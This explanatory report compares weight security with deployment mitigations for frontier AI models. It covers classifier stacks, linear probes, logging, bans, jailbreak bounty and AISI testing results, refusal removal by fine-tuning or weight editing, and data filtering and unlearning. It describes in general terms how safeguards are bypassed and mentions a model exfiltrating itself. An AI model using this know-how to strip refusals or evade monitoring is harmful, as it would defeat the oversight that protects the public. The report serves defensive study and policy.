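# Weight security and deployment mitigations: two kinds of safeguard for dangerous AI capabilities

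## Model weights, deployment and the two families of safeguards

Developers of the most capable AI models use two families of safeguards against the models' dangerous abilities. Security mitigations, also called weight security, protect the computer files that make up the model from theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations limit what people can get out of the model while the company runs it for them. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, its chatbot may refuse every dangerous question while an intruder copies the model off the company's network.

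### Weights and serving

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for multiplying and adding them. The weights start out random, and training on enormous quantities of text adjusts them gradually until the program's output becomes useful. They store nearly everything the model can do, including its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its skill at writing code. They also store its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the developer adds through further training (safety training). Producing a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips and a long time, but copying one takes only as long as moving a large file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer knowing.

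Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the weights private and serve the model, which means they load the weights onto their own servers or a cloud partner's and answer requests from there. A user sends a request through an app, or from other software through an application programming interface (API). The server uses the weights to compute an answer and sends back only that answer.

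Under this arrangement, every request and answer passes through machines that the developer runs or has contracts for, so the developer can screen traffic, keep records, close accounts, or quickly replace the model with a safer one.

Some developers take a middle course and let customers fine-tune a model (continue its training on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, treated a fine-tuning service and a release of weights as separate forms of deployment, each needing its own safety tests. It warned that those tests might be difficult or impossible for a dangerous model to pass if users could download it or fine-tune it without moderation, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards.

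### Frontier frameworks and capability thresholds

Anthropic's policy was the first frontier framework, a published policy in which a developer ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

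When announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. This level is called the capability threshold. A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic defined this help by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

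A threshold of this kind concerns what a model can do, so a model that refuses every question about pathogens can still exceed it. Anthropic therefore committed to testing models without their safety training, on the assumption that attackers might get around that training or steal the weights.

Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Given this uncertainty, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, beginning in May 2025. In practice, a threshold can trigger safeguards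 when a developer can no longer rule a capability out, which may be well before anyone has demonstrated it.

### How the two families got their names

In 2024, Google DeepMind set out "two kinds of mitigations" in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Security mitigations were meant to prevent the exfiltration of model weights, which is unauthorized copying out of the systems that store them. Deployment mitigations were meant to manage access to dangerous capabilities in models in use and to prevent those capabilities from being expressed.

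Google set separate levels for security and deployment safeguards. The security levels ranged from ordinary corporate measures, such as multi-factor authentication, to an arrangement under which people generally could not access the weights, even with a colleague's approval. The deployment levels started with safety training and general filters against misuse. The highest level was high confidence that nobody could access the capability, though Google acknowledged that how to achieve this technically was still an open research problem.

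In 2023 Anthropic had drawn a slightly different distinction, classifying risks rather than measures as Google did. "Deployment risks" came from active use of a model by customers or the company's own staff. "Containment risks" came from "merely possessing a powerful AI model". Anthropic's two examples were a thief using a stolen model to build weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping on its own while the company was using it internally. Anthropic's 2024 policy switched to two sets of standards, Security Standards and Deployment Standards, which closely match Google's two categories.

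Anthropic defined its Security Standards by reference to malicious actors who might steal or compromise a model, and a model that escapes by itself does not quite fit that description. Anthropic said at the time that it expected to refine the framework to address the risk of an AI system working against its operators. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since closed part of this gap by listing protection against a model exfiltrating itself among the benefits of weight security. It also extends weight security to cover unauthorized modification of weights, since someone who can alter a model in place can remove its safeguards without stealing it.

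Weight security has consistently governed whether a developer may create and keep a model, while deployment mitigations have governed whether anyone may use it. Anthropic said in 2024 that it could continue training a model if it met the relevant Security Standard, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. Its emergency measures also differed. If the company could not protect a deployed model against misuse, even with interim measures, it would replace the model with a less capable one. If it could not protect the weights against theft, it would delete them.

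A capability may also call for more of one family of safeguards than the other. For the weapons threshold described above, Anthropic required both standards at the higher level. For a model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it required at least the higher Security Standard and expected to need something stronger, because the danger depends largely on who has the model.

By METR's count, all twelve published frameworks include deployment mitigations, and all but one, from the South Korean company Naver, include weight security. The two families overlap somewhat. One of Google's deployment levels in 2024 included a security level among its requirements, and a rule about which employees may query an unreleased model could reasonably go under either heading.

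### External and internal deployment

Developers use "deployment" to mean more than a public launch. External deployment makes a model available to people outside the company, from a few trusted testers to anyone with an internet connection. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model is later released.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Later, as the model gains access to more things, OpenAI relies more on the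 model's trained behaviour and the controls built around it.

Companies disagree on how far deployment mitigations should apply to internal use. Anthropic's 2024 standards covered employees as well as customers. Google's 2026 framework requires deployment mitigations against misuse only for external deployment, because Google judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with staff who might misuse a model. The framework also requires deployment mitigations for high-risk internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research or that might undermine human control.

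The weights need protection through all three stages because they exist from the moment training begins. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release and appropriate security controls during development. A model at the higher level, Critical, needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so fall under this requirement.

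### One dangerous capability, two paths to harm

The risk of a model helping someone make biological weapons illustrates the different roles of the two families of safeguards. In 2024 Google set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. It reasoned that amateurs cannot develop many of these threats because they do not know how to acquire and misuse the agents, and that a model might supply that knowledge. Suppose a developer has trained a model above this threshold and serves it to the public.

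A would-be attacker with a science degree opens an account and asks for help. His request goes to the developer's servers, where several deployment mitigations can stop it. A classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text, may block the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, safety training should lead the main model to refuse. If the model answers anyway, a classifier can block the answer before he sees it. If he does see it, the developer may still have a record of the exchange. In 2023, Anthropic committed to retaining requests and answers for at least 30 days for models at this level, and to working with law enforcement in the most serious cases. The developer can also close the account and fix the weakness that let him through.

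Repair matters because a weapons project presumably needs many correct answers over a long period, so one lucky answer may not help the attacker much. Consistent with this, Anthropic's 2024 standard required testers to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help *consistently*, which is a weaker requirement than showing that no trick ever works. Weight security is irrelevant here because the attacker didn't access the weights or need to.

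A thief instead breaks into the developer's systems, for example by obtaining an employee's password or finding a flaw in the company's software. She reaches a machine that holds the weights, copies them, and loads them onto her own hardware. Weight security can stop her at any point until the copy is complete. After that, the developer can no longer intervene, because its classifiers run on its own servers, its logs don't record her questions, and she has no account for it to close. The copied model still has its refusal training, but she can remove that with further training. METR therefore notes that deployment mitigations work only while the developer has the weights securely in its possession.

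In its 2026 framework, Google recommends a fairly moderate level of security for models that could help an amateur grow a pathogen. Its rationale is roughly that the people such a model would help most, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of exfiltration. This argument works well enough if the person who steals the weights is also the person who makes the weapon. But a skilled group might steal the weights for money or prestige and then post them online, giving every amateur access to a copy without filters. Google itself says that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging. The level of security needed therefore depends heavily on how likely a capable thief is to pass the weights on, and Google's stated rationale includes no estimate of that likelihood.

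Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Anthropic expects the argument about product use to require restrictions on the model's behaviour, or quick detection of misuse, that attackers cannot reliably get around. It expects the argument about theft to require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the outside software that runs on company machines.

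If the developer decides the model is too dangerous to release, users can't access its dangerous capabilities because there is no public service to ask. But the weights are still on the developer's machines, so they are no harder to steal than before.

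## How deployment mitigations limit a model that is being served

If the developer does release the model, the would-be attacker with the science degree has to get past its deployment mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, reports that its members typically combine several mitigations and describes weaknesses in each. Some take effect before he sees an answer, while others affect his account, or the next person who tries the same method, days later.

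### Safety training

Developers add the first layer before release by training the model on examples of dangerous requests followed by refusals. They also have people, or other AI models working from written principles, compare answers to the same request, then train the model towards the preferred answers. The trained model still processes the whole conversation, but it is more likely to decline when the conversation looks dangerous.

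This tendency can lead the model to refuse a patient's ordinary medical question because it resembles a dangerous one, and it can fail to stop the model from answering a dangerous question worded unusually. The model still has the underlying capability, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this layer.

Developers can instead try to keep the capability out of the model by removing dangerous material from the training data. This would be more thorough if it worked, but much of the biology that could help a weapon-maker also helps vaccine designers. A model may also work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts. The Forum therefore recommends filtering only alongside other safeguards.

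### Classifiers on requests and answers

The next layer is a set of classifiers that check what goes into the main model and what comes out, so it doesn't rely on that model's own judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes sample requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these samples, adds known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results together with a pool of harmless material. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

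The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the request. The other checked the answer as the main model produced it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the server cut the answer off. This let users watch an answer appear as usual, without waiting for a check at the end.

A stricter classifier threshold blocks more innocent requests (false positives) but misses fewer dangerous ones (false negatives). The classifiers also need computing power because they run on every exchange.

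To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur needs many answers and can't check them. Another model graded each answer against a list of expected details and compared it with what an unguarded model would provide.

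In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the graders required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six. Participants still extracted some harmful information, and they exposed an ordinary software fault that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer.

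The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so this result is weak evidence about a practical product. Anthropic built a second version and tested it mostly with automated attacks. The model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. Computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 extra refusals, most of them presumably of innocent people. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws) on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

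### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes to this design. The first was to use a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the system more robust but required about 50% more compute.

Second, they put a classifier that takes little compute in front of a better one. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

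Third, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned factor and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

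The probe's training labels mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to classify the exchange before it is finished, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that it was not penalised for letting a harmless opening through. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

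In the final system, a high probe score triggers the second classifier, and the server combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had paid attackers try to make four systems answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows costs relative to the older two-classifier design, which is set at 100.

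| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

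The cost saving is the clearest result. If the older design cost about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The robustness ranking is much less well supported, because one more successful attack on the last system would have doubled the rate of successful attacks on it, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

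Nobody in the last test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody in the bounty had found a universal jailbreak for the third system either, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore fairly weak evidence about what the best attackers can do.

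### Logs and account bans

If an attacker does get an answer, the developer can still find out later by running slower, more powerful classifiers over stored conversations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the stricter safeguards it adopted that May, explains that these offline monitors perform better because no user is waiting for them. The developer can also use them to see how often the live classifiers miss harmful content or flag harmless content, but they can't take back an answer the attacker has already read.

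This layer depends on logs, which reduce users' privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic to its most capable models be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It said it needed the data partly to detect attacks spread across many requests, which a classifier looking at a single exchange could miss. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions because of the policy.

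Human reviewers can examine cases that the software cannot clearly classify, but they are slow, and their work gives strangers access to private conversations. The developer can ban users the reviewers judge dangerous, but a mistaken ban cuts off a legitimate customer, and even a correct one may achieve little if the attacker can return the next day under another name.

### Identity checks and trusted access

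Bans depend on the developer knowing, at least roughly, who its users are. The Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks strong enough to make it difficult for one person to open many accounts. Because these checks only verify who the customer is, they can't detect a harmful request from someone who passes them. They also take time, and a developer may lack the information it needs to do them.

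On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Identity checks also let a developer relax its safeguards for some users. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and their questions may look like an attacker's. Under the 2025 scheme, Anthropic would exempt organisations from particular classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It continued to monitor them and could turn the classifiers back on.

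Trusted access can fail if an employee at an approved organisation is dishonest or has their password stolen. The Forum suggests requiring users with extra access to follow good security practice, so the developer's safeguard depends partly on its customers. Vetting also tends to favour established institutions. A good scientist at a small laboratory may struggle to qualify, especially since the 2025 scheme was for organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic.

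### One set of weights, two models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much a model's behaviour can depend on deployment mitigations. Anthropic launched both in June 2026, Fable for the general public and Mythos for a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have the same underlying weights.

When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to train another model on its answers, the server sends the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, and reported that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. On tests of skills such as writing code to exploit software flaws, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same, and Mythos 5 scored far higher. The weights can't explain the difference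 between Fable and Mythos, so it must come from how the servers handle requests.

The two versions share whatever safety training the weights contain, so the controls are only partly outside the model. The outside part is relatively easy to change. Anthropic chose to launch Fable with almost all biology questions blocked rather than hold it back for weeks or months while building a more precise classifier. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable could now help with lab results and clinical questions, but still not with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

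Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable's classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a company's systems to test them. They also block a large fraction of low-risk security work, though Anthropic expects to allow much of it. Routine tasks, such as fixing known flaws, should get through. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

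This margin also caused problems for people other than biologists and security professionals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the successors it released in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) again reports that the two models have identical weights. The cyber safety margin is wider because the model is more capable, but the company says the classifiers block fewer requests unintentionally than Fable 5's did at launch. The classifiers also now allow everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities.

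### Bug bounties and rapid patching

No developer can find every jailbreak itself, so Anthropic pays outsiders to report them. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. In 2025, Anthropic described a method that uses a language model to generate many variations on a reported attack, then trains a classifier on them to block similar attempts. The method helps less against attacks that differ from the original.

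In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. A patch of this kind can thus catch more misuse but block more harmless requests, at least until the developer has time to refine it.

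Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about. A bounty programme will not reveal an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, so the developer's main chance of noticing him is to check the logs.

### How much effort jailbreaks take

Outside measurements of deployment mitigations come mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its main measure is how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

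Resistance to jailbreaks has improved unevenly across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies attributes the progress to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models. He found that a model's general capability correlated only weakly with its resistance (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). A developer can therefore protect the subjects it worries about most and leave others fairly exposed.

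Testers continued to find weaknesses in deployment mitigations in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief testing window before the model's June launch.

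These figures contrast with the results of Anthropic's bounties, in which people spent more than a thousand hours without success. The tests used different systems, questions and standards of success, and AISI's specialists are probably much better at breaking safeguards than the average bounty hunter. The expert successes outside Anthropic's own bounty suggest that skill matters a great deal.

Six hours of expert work might well deter an amateur, unless someone else has already done the work and posted the result, but it would not deter a well-funded group. A real attacker's failed attempts may lead the developer to close his account, which presumably isn't a risk for an invited tester. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on difficult science questions, but 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks. The size of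 the drop varied, which is a reason for caution, since an attacker could look for a jailbreak that does less damage.

### Judging the residual risk before release

The developer must decide whether the risk that remains despite these layers is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process that starts with the model's capabilities and the people who might misuse them. The developer then tests each safeguard separately to locate faults, and tests them together, which can reveal failures that the separate tests miss. Finally, it judges the remaining risk in light of who will have access to the model.

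Anthropic first considered what Fable 5 could do without safeguards. It treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had, and thought that without safeguards the model could still significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence for these mitigations was mostly the absence of successful attacks. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, and an outside partner found that Fable complied with none of the partner's single harmful cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 published jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Its stated goal was to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could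 detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Assessing these mitigations is a matter of judgement rather than calculation. The Forum notes that some developers are experimenting with structured written arguments for safety, and with ways to turn safeguard test results into risk estimates. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

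Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw at that time would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one model adds to the danger, but a developer's residual risk can fall simply because its competitors have released equally dangerous models.

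The June dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about this comparison. The US government imposed its order after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the models had been offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is.

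### The servers behind the safeguards

Safety training is stored in the weights, but classifiers, logs and account controls work only on requests that pass through servers the developer controls. When other companies host the models, the developer has to extend these safeguards to their machines. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it ran the same live classifiers in every such environment, and that it also ran offline monitoring, with some technical differences between environments.

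## What happens to deployment safeguards when weights are stolen

The file copied by the thief in the earlier example doesn't contain most of the developer's deployment mitigations. Google says weight security matters for models with dangerous capabilities because anyone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". The thief avoids the safeguards deployed with the model by running it somewhere else, but she has to remove the trained-in ones herself because they are part of the copy.

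### Safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that people who run a model on their own machines can leave out the classifiers. A thief who also steals the classifiers has no reason to switch them on, except perhaps to practise attacks on the developer's public service. A linear probe works on the main model's own activations, but it is a separate set of numbers, so the thief can leave it out too.

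Logs, identity checks and bans don't affect the thief either, because she has no account and her questions never reach the developer.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so someone who stole the restricted public model would also have the version that Anthropic reserves for a small group of organisations.

Developers can't patch a stolen copy. A retrained classifier protects only the developer's own service, and better safety training in the next version of a model does nothing for copies of the previous one. A jailbreak that works on the stolen copy will keep working, and the thief can try thousands of them without anyone noticing. The thief can therefore get around the model's safety training more easily than an ordinary user can, even without changing the weights.

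### How little retraining removes refusals

Safety training is the only standard deployment mitigation that remains in place after the weights are stolen. Researchers study how long it lasts by experimenting on open-weight models, which give them the same access to the weights that a thief would have.

The finding that a model's safety training can be undone dates to 2023, according to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper on defending open-weight models. That year, Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals by training them on a handful of harmful examples, and found that even harmless training data could have the same effect. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to a small part of a model's internal activity and showed how to remove them by editing the weights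 directly, without further training. Others then turned this method into public tools.

Such an edit now takes minutes on consumer hardware, according to Russinovich, and edited versions of essentially every popular open-weight model appear online within days of its release, so most people who want a model without refusals don't need to know how to make one.

Recent retraining experiments are about as discouraging. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after training on only 10 harmful examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, refused less than 30% of the time on three sets of adversarial requests. Qwen-14B, a larger and more capable model, lost its refusals in much the same way. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals. This could help a developer that runs a fine-tuning service, but a thief can choose how to train the model and would presumably not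 use this method.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that 1,000 such examples reduced models' safety scores by more than 60% on average. This is a serious problem for a fine-tuning service, because a check for harmful training data would find nothing wrong. It matters less to a thief, whose training data nobody checks.

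Refusals are probably easy to remove because safety training changes so little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. Further training can remove the wrapper without having to teach the model anything new.

Someone who steals a model's weights may end up with a better assistant than someone who jailbreaks it. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4, but Rescorla says that people can remove refusals from current open-weight models with minimal loss of function.

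These experiments are limited evidence about a stolen frontier model. Many of the tested models are small, and developers with private weights don't publish detailed tests of this kind on their best models. Russinovich notes that standard weight edits sometimes fail, and that refusals in newer models seem to depend on more of the model than they did in 2024. Still, a thief could try many methods, and the record on open-weight models suggests that one of them would work fairly quickly.

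### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

The argument so far assumes that the weights still contain the dangerous ability and that the model only refuses to use it. If a developer could remove the ability itself, a thief who stripped out the refusals would gain very little. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that safeguards must depend on keeping the weights secret.

The most direct approach is unlearning, further training intended to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small amounts of targeted training may restore what the developer erased, and that a model may also reconstruct it from related knowledge it still has. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts, including unlearning, and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps or fewer. In each step, the training program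 processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights once.

Tamper-resistant training is instead meant to shape the weights so that later retraining fails. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, a well-known version, because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because other researchers had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent. Russinovich reports that in 2026 researchers broke both TAR and a newer method, SEAM, while preserving the models' abilities. He also cites work concluding that retraining adapted to the particular defence defeats this class of methods.

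### Filtering the training data

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge, whereas filtering the training text is meant to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested filtering on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

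The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions where they could not compare a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted this attack throughout, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training had. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the effect of the comparison method.

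This was a big improvement, but the attack was cheap. Four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one run at about $50. That estimate treats 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted up to that point, so a full recovery might cost more. Even ten times as much training would cost only about $500. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which won't be true of some attackers.

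Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids rather than from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion weights. In the two largest models, this filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins significantly worse, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same.

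Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The retraining made that model slightly worse at other proteins, but this might not matter to a thief interested in viruses.

Developers can also filter training data more precisely, by removing individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. For whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30.

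The factor of 7,000 measures how weak the filtered model is on the removed material before anyone attacks it, not how much more effort an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's retraining tests, filtering was about 10 times more robust than a leading unlearning method, a useful but much smaller advantage.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to train the model on before it matched an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for their smallest and largest models, in millions of tokens.

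| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression was about 20 times as durable as filtering alone in the largest model, and its advantage grew with size. It also did some damage to biology, though less than to medicine. If the trend held for frontier models, which are far larger, suppression might become a real obstacle, but the study provides little evidence on whether it would.

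Undoing the suppression still took little text, about 0.01% as much as the roughly 20 billion tokens Glarou and Jaggi used to train their largest model. On tests of medical knowledge, as opposed to predicting medical text, the suppressed model remained behind the model with whole-document filtering even after a longer attack.

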